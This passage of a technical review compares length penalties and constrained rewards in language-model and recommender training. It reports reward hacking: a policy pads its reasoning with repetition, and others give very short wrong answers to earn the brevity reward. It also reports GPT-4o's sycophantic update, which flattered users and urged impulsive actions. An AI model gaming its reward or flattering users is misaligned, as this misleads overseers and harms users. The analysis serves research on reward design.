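Average reasoning length still grew during training despite the length penalty, with some pauses and declines. Very long outputs often contained gibberish and repeated words, which GRPO penalised less than it would have in shorter outputs because it averages over the tokens within each output before it averages over outputs. Each token of a 16,000-token output therefore counts an eighth as much as a token of a 2,000-token output. Counting all tokens equally added only one point to the score but made length grow more steadily.

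Yu and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty because they argued that a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point, so nothing in the reward directly protected fluency. They tracked how varied the policy's token choices were but didn't track readability.

### A penalty relative to other attempts

Kimi k1.5's reward compares each output with other attempts at the same problem. The length bonus of an output with n tokens is

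bonus = 0.5 − (n − n_min) / (n_max − n_min),

where n_min and n_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest attempts. A correct answer gets the bonus, positive or negative. A wrong answer gets min(0, bonus), so it can lose points for length but can't gain any. The trainer multiplies the result by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness.

Three correct attempts of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens get 0.5, 0 and −0.5. If all three are wrong, they get 0, 0 and −0.5. The policy therefore can't earn a bonus by giving up early, but a long failure can still score lower than a short one. This could discourage long attempts at problems that the policy can't yet solve.

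The scale moves with the policy, like the moving clip that Fu and colleagues tested. If all three attempts halve in length, their bonuses stay the same. Attempts of 2,000, 2,005 and 2,010 tokens would also get 0.5, 0 and −0.5. So the pressure to shorten does not weaken as the answers get shorter, and only the reward for correctness counteracts it.

In early trials the penalty slowed learning, so Kimi Team and colleagues first trained without it and switched it on later. To produce a model with short answers, they added a separate training phase with the penalty and a much lower maximum length. This model solved 60.8 per cent of AIME 2024 problems with an average of 3,272 tokens, while the full-length model solved 77.5 per cent. The gap suggests that shorter reasoning reduces accuracy on hard problems, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the maximum length changed too.

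### How a policy gamed length by repeating itself

Yeo and colleagues wanted shorter chains when the model succeeds and longer ones when it fails. Their reward for an output of n tokens is

R = r_L + ½ (r₀ − r_L) (1 + cos(πn/L)),

where L is the maximum length, r₀ the reward at zero length and r_L the reward as the output approaches the maximum. In the main runs, r₀ and r_L were 2 and 1 for correct answers, and −10 and 0 for wrong ones. An output that ran out of space got −10. With a maximum of 14,336 tokens, the rewards are:

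| Length in tokens | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3,584 | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| 14,336 (out of space) | −10 | −10 |

This reward kept length and accuracy steadier during training than a reward for correctness alone, and led to better test results. But with enough training, the policy began to exploit it. On hard questions, it lengthened its chains of thought by repeating text instead of learning to solve the problem. It also made less use of the word "alternatively", a word Yeo and colleagues counted as a sign that the model was trying another approach.

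In the table, a wrong answer that grows from 3,584 to 10,752 tokens gains 7.1 points, whereas shortening a correct answer by the same amount gains only 0.7. If the policy can't solve a problem, it gets the most reward by making its answer as long as possible, and repetition is an easy way to do that. Yeo and colleagues saw more repetition when training accuracy was low, which fits this explanation because more answers were then wrong.

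They responded by penalising repetition. When the output repeats a sequence of 40 tokens, each token in the repeat loses 0.05 points, for a total of 2 points. The penalty applies to the copied tokens, and a discount factor controls how much of it also reaches earlier tokens. A token 1,000 places earlier receives 37 per cent of the penalty with a factor of 0.999, and almost none with a factor of 0.99.

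The table shows the percentage accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model before this training and after training with different discount factors. A factor of 1 means no discount.

| Factor for correctness | Factor for repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
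| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

A slight discount on the repetition penalty gave the best results on three of the four tests. Discounting the correctness reward was harmful because early steps then got almost no credit for the final answer and the model abandoned approaches too quickly.

The run with the repetition penalty produced shorter chains and higher test scores than the run without it. The penalty applies only to exact copies, so a policy could in principle still pad its reasoning with reworded repetition.

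The same combination worked on the 7-billion-parameter model, raising accuracy from 84.0 to 85.9 per cent on MATH-500 and from 24.4 to 26.9 per cent on AIME, whereas training on correctness alone collapsed. Another variant rewarded longer correct answers more, on a scale from 0 to 10 points. Answers then grew longer very rapidly, and the model became worse at finishing within the window.

With the same number of training samples, a window of about 8,000 tokens gave better results than one of 4,000 or 16,000. Yeo and colleagues think a model needs more training to make use of a longer window.

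### Exact length or maximum length

Aggarwal and Welleck tested both a target and a ceiling on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They added an instruction to each problem, such as to think for 1,000 tokens, with the number chosen at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward for an exact length was

correct − 0.0003 × |target − n|,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. With a target of 1,000 tokens, a correct answer of 1,500 tokens earns 0.85, and so does one of 500. The model therefore has a reason to pad easy problems.

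For a maximum length, the reward was

correct × clip( α (maximum − n) + 0.5, 0, 1 ),

where the clip keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. If α is again 0.0003 and the maximum is 1,000, correct answers of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 tokens earn 0.65, 0.50 and 0.35. This isn't a pure ceiling, because shorter answers still earn more below the maximum. Nor is it a strict one, since a correct answer can run over by almost 1,700 tokens before it earns nothing. Unlike the constraints with multipliers, both rewards keep a fixed weight and apply to each output separately.

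For short answers, the maximum did better on every test:

| Reward | AIME 2025 | MATH | AMC | OlympiadBench | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact length | 9.2% | 70.6% | 49.7% | 35.5% | 41.2% | 758 |
| Maximum length | 11.9% | 78.3% | 55.9% | 38.5% | 46.2% | 720 |

This comparison favours the maximum-length model, because Aggarwal and Welleck made it by training the finished exact-length model for 120 more steps. Some of the gain may come from the extra training.

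On hard problems, the advantage is less clear. The fairest baseline is the same starting model trained further with a limit of 4,000 tokens but no length reward.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40.2% | 27.3% |
| 4,000-token limit, no length reward | 32.1% | 25.4% |
| Exact length | 24.8% | 22.5% |
| Maximum length | 27.3% | 21.5% |
| Exact length, 1,024 tokens requested | 10.2% | 12.3% |
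| Maximum length, 1,024 tokens requested | 16.3% | 11.9% |

The paper claims that the maximum-length model matches this baseline overall, but it scored 4.8 points lower on AIME 2024 and 3.9 points lower on AIME 2025. It scored higher than the exact-length model on AIME 2024 and slightly lower on AIME 2025, though with only 30 problems in each contest, the 2025 gap between those two models is too small to mean much. Asking for about 1,000 tokens roughly halved accuracy in most cases, whichever reward the model was trained on.

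In one example, the model with 512 tokens set up a problem about complex numbers correctly but added 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600 instead of 291,600. With 3,600 tokens, it got the sum and the answer right. Words associated with checking and correction were about twice as frequent in outputs of 4,096 tokens as in those of 512.

The exact-length model's average length on mathematics problems was within about 3 per cent of the request, though individual answers typically missed it by 18 per cent. Another 500 steps of training reduced this error to 10 per cent but slightly lowered accuracy at long lengths, which Aggarwal and Welleck suggest was because the model had less freedom to exceed the target on harder problems. On general-knowledge questions, the average length was off by 41 per cent, mainly because the model's answers fell short of long targets when there was little to work out.

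Both versions learned to limit their reasoning, and with budgets of 512 or 1,024 tokens they scored 20 to 25 percentage points above s1, a method that cuts the reasoning off when the budget runs out. The two rewards can also be used in sequence. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training for about 300 steps with the exact-length reward, to teach control over length, and then about 100 with the maximum-length reward, to shorten the reasoning where possible. The report doesn't show which reward works better.

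The designs differ most in how they treat wrong answers, which are common on hard problems:

| Design | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | Length matters only near the limit | Same |
| Kimi k1.5 | Shorter answers earn more | Longer answers lose more |
| Yeo and colleagues | Shorter answers earn slightly more | Longer answers lose much less |
| L1, exact length | Answers closer to the target earn more | Same |
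| L1, maximum length | Shorter answers earn more | Length has no effect |

If every attempt at a problem is wrong, L1's maximum-length reward gives each of them zero, regardless of length. The exact-length reward still favours attempts closer to the target length. This is a reason to prefer the maximum-length reward on hard problems, although the AIME results are too close to confirm it.

### Limits that depend on the problem

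As *CODA* (2026) points out, L1 requires the user to set a budget for each request. The user may not know how hard the problem is, and a budget that suits an easy problem can be far too small for a hard one. Much of the work in 2026 therefore tries to make the limit depend on the problem.

A simple penalty per token can greatly reduce accuracy. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model with one point for a correct answer and a deduction of 0.005 per token. After 50 steps, its answers to school mathematics problems had shrunk from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, while accuracy had fallen from 53.9 to 35.6 per cent. The average reward, calculated from these test results, still rose from 0.15 to 0.21, so the policy had improved by the measure it was trained on. The penalty was far too large, since 100 tokens cancelled half the reward for a correct answer. A smaller penalty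 might have done less harm. The paper used this run as a baseline for its own method, which replaces some written steps with internal representations, so the number of written tokens no longer measures how much reasoning takes place.

Even a small penalty often lowers accuracy, according to *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), partly because it doesn't match the difficulty of the problem. *HMPO* (2026) describes another way in which it fails, where the model writes very short wrong answers to collect the reward for brevity. Its remedy is to multiply the length reward by correctness, much like the conditional length reward of Liu and colleagues:

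R = correct × min( 1, cos(πn/2b) + λ ) if n is below the budget b, and 0 otherwise.

If b is 4,000 and λ is 0.2 (an invented value), every correct answer of up to about 1,640 tokens gets the full point, so shortening it further doesn't raise the reward. But a correct answer over the budget gets nothing, the same as a wrong one. This rule is stricter than L1's maximum and could be harmful if the budget is too low for a hard problem.

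Other methods estimate difficulty from the share of attempts that succeed. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes an adaptive penalty that is larger for easy problems and smaller for hard ones. *PACE* (2026) applies the same principle to a penalty based on the shortest and longest attempts, like Kimi k1.5's. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) starts with a penalty on outputs near the maximum length, like DAPO's, and multiplies it for correct answers by s^γ, where s is the share of successful attempts. With γ = 1, a correct answer to a problem that the policy solves in two of eight attempts receives a quarter of the usual penalty. Outputs cut off at the length limit always receive the full penalty, so that the policy can't exploit the reduction by using the whole budget.

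The penalty can also vary within a chain. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a fixed penalty for every reasoning step severely reduced accuracy on AIME. Dividing a total penalty evenly among the steps avoided this loss, giving an average accuracy of 53.4 per cent with 4,676 tokens. Weighting the penalty differently for each step gave the same average accuracy with 3,486 tokens, a quarter fewer. This suggests that a substantial part of the reasoning was unnecessary, but a uniform penalty also removes steps the model needs.

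*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) trains the model to solve several problems within one budget, for example three problems in 5,120 tokens, with no reward for unfinished problems and no per-token penalty. The model can use tokens saved on an easy problem for a harder one, which it couldn't do if each answer had its own limit. The paper reports that this works substantially better than explicit length penalties and that the model stays efficient when it solves one problem at a time. A possible weakness is that long reasoning on the first problem leaves fewer tokens for the rest.

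*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lets the user choose a level of effort instead of a number of tokens. In training, the penalty per token falls exponentially as the requested effort rises, so equal steps in effort should add roughly equal numbers of tokens. Training sets no fixed token budget, and the total penalty has a ceiling. A ceiling on a penalty has the opposite effect from a ceiling on a reward, because once an output reaches it, the penalty no longer discourages further tokens. DAPO avoids this because it stops generation at the length where its penalty reaches the maximum.

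## Reports from deployed systems

Some companies that run video feeds and chatbots have reported how they constrained, combined or limited rewards in real products. These reports can show that a method worked at scale and what the company measured, but they rarely show what would have happened without the method. Live tests, which randomly assign users to the old or new system, come closest to showing this. However, they cover only the metrics the company chose and the days the test lasted, and the company decides which tests to publish.

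### Watch time and completion ratio

A video recommendation system is a policy that picks videos instead of words. Its operator wants satisfied viewers but can't observe satisfaction directly, so platforms use imperfect proxies. Chebrolu's *Engagement Optimization in Large-Scale Video Platforms* lists watch time, completion rate and likes among them.

Watch time is the number of seconds a viewer spends on a video, and the completion ratio is the share of the video that they watch. Both take little computation, but watch time favours long videos and the completion ratio favours short ones. Someone who finishes a 10-second clip produces a completion ratio of 100 per cent but only 10 seconds of watch time, while someone who watches four minutes of a ten-minute lecture produces 40 per cent and 240 seconds. A system that maximises either metric can therefore raise its score by changing the length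 of the videos it recommends, whether or not viewers are any happier. Video makers can also exploit the metrics by shortening or padding their videos.

YouTube has told video makers that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value", according to *Which YouTube Metric Matters Most?*, a page by the vendor OutlierKit. The mix of signals varies by device, since a like is easier to give on a phone than on a television.

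### Watch time under constraints at Kuaishou

In *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023) aimed to maximise watch time while keeping the total of each other response, such as shares or comments, above a minimum. Ten of the paper's twelve authors worked at the Chinese video company Kuaishou.

Adding watch time and viewers' other responses together in one reward works badly because the other responses are so rare. In a public dataset of 68 million video views, viewers liked 1.6 per cent of the videos, commented on 0.24 per cent and marked 0.05 per cent with "hate". Every view produces some watch time, so watch time dominates the sum. Readability similarly dominated translation quality in Ichihara and colleagues' experiments.

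Cai and colleagues therefore trained in two stages. They first trained a policy π₂ only to increase interactions such as shares. Then they trained the main policy to increase watch time, with a penalty for moving away from π₂. With one such earlier policy, the best main policy is

π(a) proportional to π₂(a) exp( A(a)/λ ),

where A(a) is the advantage in watch time of recommendation a, and λ is a fixed weight. This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with λ in place of β and an interaction-seeking policy as the reference model. So the live system enforced no minimum number of shares, and its multiplier did not respond to a shortfall as in Moskovitz and colleagues' method. It protected the secondary metrics indirectly, by staying close to a policy that was good at them.

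For the live test, they split users into groups and trained each policy for a couple of days. They then froze the policies and compared them within a single day. The figures show the change from the platform's default ranking model:

| Policy | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of watch time and interactions | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
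| Interactions only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two-stage method | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

The researchers regard a change of 0.1 per cent in watch time or 1 per cent in interactions as statistically significant. By that standard, the two-stage method clearly beat the weighted sum on shares and downloads. Its lead in watch time was 0.07 percentage points, below the threshold, although the researchers claim in the abstract that it had a significant advantage on both watch time and interactions. Compared with the interactions-only policy, it gained about a third less in shares but 0.26 percentage points more in watch time.

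Comments fell under all three policies, though the drop under the two-stage method was not significant by Cai and colleagues' standard. They attribute the decline to a natural trade-off between watching and commenting, but comments also fell slightly under the policy that ignored watch time.

Tests on the public dataset suggest that a weighted sum can hide harm to one of its signals. Compared with a policy that imitated the existing recommendations, the weighted sum raised estimated watch time by 1.7 per cent but also raised "hate" responses by 28 per cent. When a separate network predicted each response, "hate" responses fell by 8 per cent instead, and with the two-stage method they fell by 19 per cent. Much of the improvement therefore came from keeping the signals separate rather than from the constraint. These figures are estimates from old logs, and the live results don't include "hate"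 responses.

Of five values tested on the public dataset for λ, the strength of the constraint, 0.0001 gave the most interactions. Interactions dropped at the smallest value, while values above 0.0001 reduced watch time and eventually interactions too.

Cai and colleagues report that the platform has fully launched the method. Outsiders can repeat the tests on the public dataset but not the live test, and a one-day test can't show whether viewers tire of the recommendations after a month. The live test also measured only cheap metrics. People share videos that outrage them as well as videos they enjoy, so more shares don't prove that viewers were more satisfied.

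### YouTube's change from fixed weights to constraints

In *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues (2019) describe a YouTube system that predicts several viewer behaviours for each candidate video and combines the predictions into a ranking score. They argue that no single behaviour, such as a click or a comment, reflects what a video is really worth to the viewer. They report substantial improvements in recommendation quality, even though the system's objectives compete.

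Five years later, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, described a practical problem with fixed weights. Whenever engineers added an input or changed the model's architecture, the balance between the main objective (a measure of long-term user satisfaction) and the secondary ones shifted, and they often had to search for new weights.

They replaced the fixed weights with constraints. The system occasionally moves a random video to the top of the list to see how viewers respond to videos that the ranking would not have favoured. On these videos, it measures how strongly the combined score correlates with each secondary reward. It then looks for the smallest weights that keep every correlation above a set minimum. With one secondary objective, the weight is zero if the main objective already meets the minimum, and otherwise it is the solution of a quadratic equation.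 The system can therefore calculate the weight directly, without the repeated small adjustments used in training with a multiplier.

One change to the model's architecture moved a secondary metric by 13.15 per cent before the launch and by 1.46 per cent after it. Wu and colleagues consider the second figure small for that metric. This is a single example, and it concerns stability. They report gains in user satisfaction for other parts of the system, such as 0.66 per cent from a better model of how people scan a list, but none for the constraints. The engineers also still had to tune the strength of the constraints using live experiments.

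Another of their tests shows how a metric that covers only one page can mislead. The ranking normally assigns a value to viewers leaving the page without clicking, because they may come back through another part of YouTube. When the engineers set this value to zero, satisfaction from the page's recommendations rose by 0.2 per cent, but satisfaction across the platform fell by 0.46 per cent.

Five of the six authors worked at Google or Google DeepMind, and they defined and measured the satisfaction metric on the company's own data. Outsiders have questioned the use of viewers' reactions as a sign of quality. Fortune (2019) quoted Stanford researcher Becca Lewis, who objected that a score based purely on viewer feedback would rely on extremist videos getting bad reactions from their own audience. On one channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, likes outnumbered dislikes by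 more than 30 to 1 on its latest five videos. Devoted fans may both watch for hours and click "like", so adding likes to watch time or requiring a minimum number of likes doesn't expose such a video.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

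OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the causes of sycophancy in a model update. OpenAI's training combines many reward signals, whose weights shape the model's behaviour. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

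For a hypothetical example, suppose a frank answer gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.5 from user feedback, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering answer has the higher weighted average once user feedback carries more than a third of the total weight.

Combining the rewards by taking their minimum or product would not have helped in this example. The flattering answer still wins, by 0.6 to 0.5 on the minimum and by 0.54 to 0.40 on the product. Capping user feedback at 0.5 would help, because the two answers would then tie on feedback and the main reward would decide between them. A cap would suit this signal, since OpenAI considers a thumbs-down a useful sign that something went wrong but found that feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI doesn't report trying a cap.

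The checks before release missed the problem partly because they were not independent of the reward. OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures. A model trained to earn thumbs-up would probably do well on such a test. Automatic evaluations also looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the test liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases on qualitative evidence even when the metrics look good.

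The cause of the failure is much less certain than the failure. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and reports no experiment in which it retrained the model without the new signal. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, likewise attributes the problem to thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, whereas OpenAI's longer account blames several changes. Users' complaints independently confirm that the model had become sycophantic but can't establish which signal caused it. OpenAI had an interest in presenting the episode as a mistake it understood and could fix. Its admission that it overruled its own testers is more credible because it reflects badly on the company.

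### DeepSeek's limit on preference training

The Chinese company DeepSeek limited how long rewards from learned models could influence training. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model and reports that its final phase of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. Fixed rules, such as whether the final answer was correct, determined the rewards for mathematics, programming and logic, while learned models of helpfulness and safety scored responses to general requests. The team used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps, because it had found that using them for more steps could lead to gaming.

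Its evidence is a training curve on which the helpfulness reward rises while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, falls. Codeforces results were not part of the helpfulness reward, so they served as a held-out measure. But they detect only damage to reasoning, so they would miss a policy that learned to write flattering or padded answers without getting worse at programming.

The step limit is a form of early stopping for one reward signal. It may have mattered more than usual because the KL penalty was weak. In the first phase of reinforcement learning, the KL coefficient β was 0.001, and the team replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty couldn't limit the policy's total drift. The final phase kept most of these settings.

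The finished model did well both on tests of general helpfulness and on reasoning. The table compares it with the version that entered the final phase:

| Test | Before the final phase | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (judged win rate) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (judged win rate) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| Codeforces rating | 1746 | 2029 |
| AIME 2024 accuracy | 78.1 | 79.8 |

400 steps of preference training did not stop the model from improving at programming. The comparison can't show whether 200 or 800 steps would have been better, or how much of each gain came from the preference rewards. ArenaHard is also not a fully independent test, because DeepSeek used the benchmark's prompt format to collect the judgements for its helpfulness model. A different language model judged the final test, which reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it.

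*DeepSeek-R1* also includes a small experiment with an easily computed metric. An earlier model had mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so the team added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, which can't exceed 1. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, language mixing grew worse during training without the reward and stayed under control with it. Mathematics results were about the same, and programming results were slightly lower. The team accepted this trade-off because the text was easier to read.

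Outsiders can test the model DeepSeek publicly released, but they can't tell from it what longer preference training would have done. DeepSeek reported that preference training had gone wrong, and it acknowledges that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing. For tasks without a reliable reward, it relied on supervised examples and limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps.

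### Role-play with three pass-or-fail checks

Kuaishou's GameMind Lab used only cheap metrics to train chatbots that play characters in games. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report*, first trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on example conversations. The models then tended to write overlong replies, break formatting rules and copy their own earlier lines. To correct this, the lab used GRPO with the reward

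R = min( format, length, diversity ),

where each of the three scores is 0 or 1:

- **Format.** The reply must follow the rules for marking actions and using colons.
- **Length.** The reply must contain between 1 and 100 characters outside its descriptions of actions.
- **Diversity.** No sentence may be too similar to one the character has already used in the conversation.

The diversity check breaks each sentence into pairs of adjacent characters, ignoring spaces. It divides the number of distinct pairs that two sentences share by the number of distinct pairs that occur in either, and fails the reply if the result exceeds 0.4. For example, "see you soon" and "see you later" share 5 of 14 pairs, so they score 0.36 and pass. "See you soon" and "see you sooner" share 9 of 11, so they score 0.82 and fail.

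With pass-or-fail scores, the minimum equals the product, and a reply earns 1 only if it passes every check. Each check also works like a cap, since a reply of 20 characters earns no more than one of 90. But a reply that fails one check gets the same zero as one that fails all three, and if every reply in a group fails, GRPO gets no learning signal. Wang and colleagues chose this method partly because their models already passed the checks some of the time.

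The length limit ignores descriptions of actions, and the diversity check skips sentences shorter than five characters, so a policy could fill its replies with long action descriptions or very short sentences. The lab does not report that this happened.

The table gives scores out of 100 on the lab's general role-playing test before and after this training:

| Measure | 8B before | 8B after | 4B before | 4B after |
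|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 81.8 | 98.5 | 68.6 | 92.1 |
| Diversity | 85.2 | 94.9 | 85.2 | 93.4 |
| Language quality | 94.7 | 96.5 | 90.0 | 92.6 |
| Staying in character | 86.2 | 86.0 | 80.1 | 81.2 |
| Remembering earlier facts | 82.4 | 80.5 | 73.2 | 67.5 |

The large gains in length and diversity mainly show that the training worked as intended, because the test uses almost the same formulas as the reward. The test's diversity score gives full marks for similarity up to 0.4, the same threshold as in the reward, and partial marks up to 0.6. It measures repetition only within a conversation, so a character that gave every player the same reply could still get full marks.

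Language quality is a better test of fluency, since it was not part of the reward. A judge scored each reply on grammar, natural wording and complete meaning. The scores rose by about two points for both models, so the checks did not damage fluency by this measure. The checks may have partly repaired damage from the earlier training. The original 8-billion-parameter model, told to keep its replies short, had scored 98.2, higher than after either stage. The original 4-billion-parameter model had scored only 86.9.

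Both models' memory scores fell on this test, possibly because recalling a fact often means repeating earlier words, which the diversity check discourages. The drop could also be noise, because each conversation tests memory only once. On a smaller set of conversations with characters from the lab's own game world, the smaller model's memory score rose, and the larger model's varied by about 14 points between runs.

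The lab did not compare the minimum with a weighted sum, so its results don't show that the minimum was the better rule. The final models also had further training after this stage, to restore abilities such as using software tools. Kuaishou has an interest in the models' success, and members of the same lab built the benchmark. Wang and colleagues report no player ratings. They acknowledge that neither the reward nor the benchmark measures whether a character is interesting, which they think often matters more to players than accuracy.
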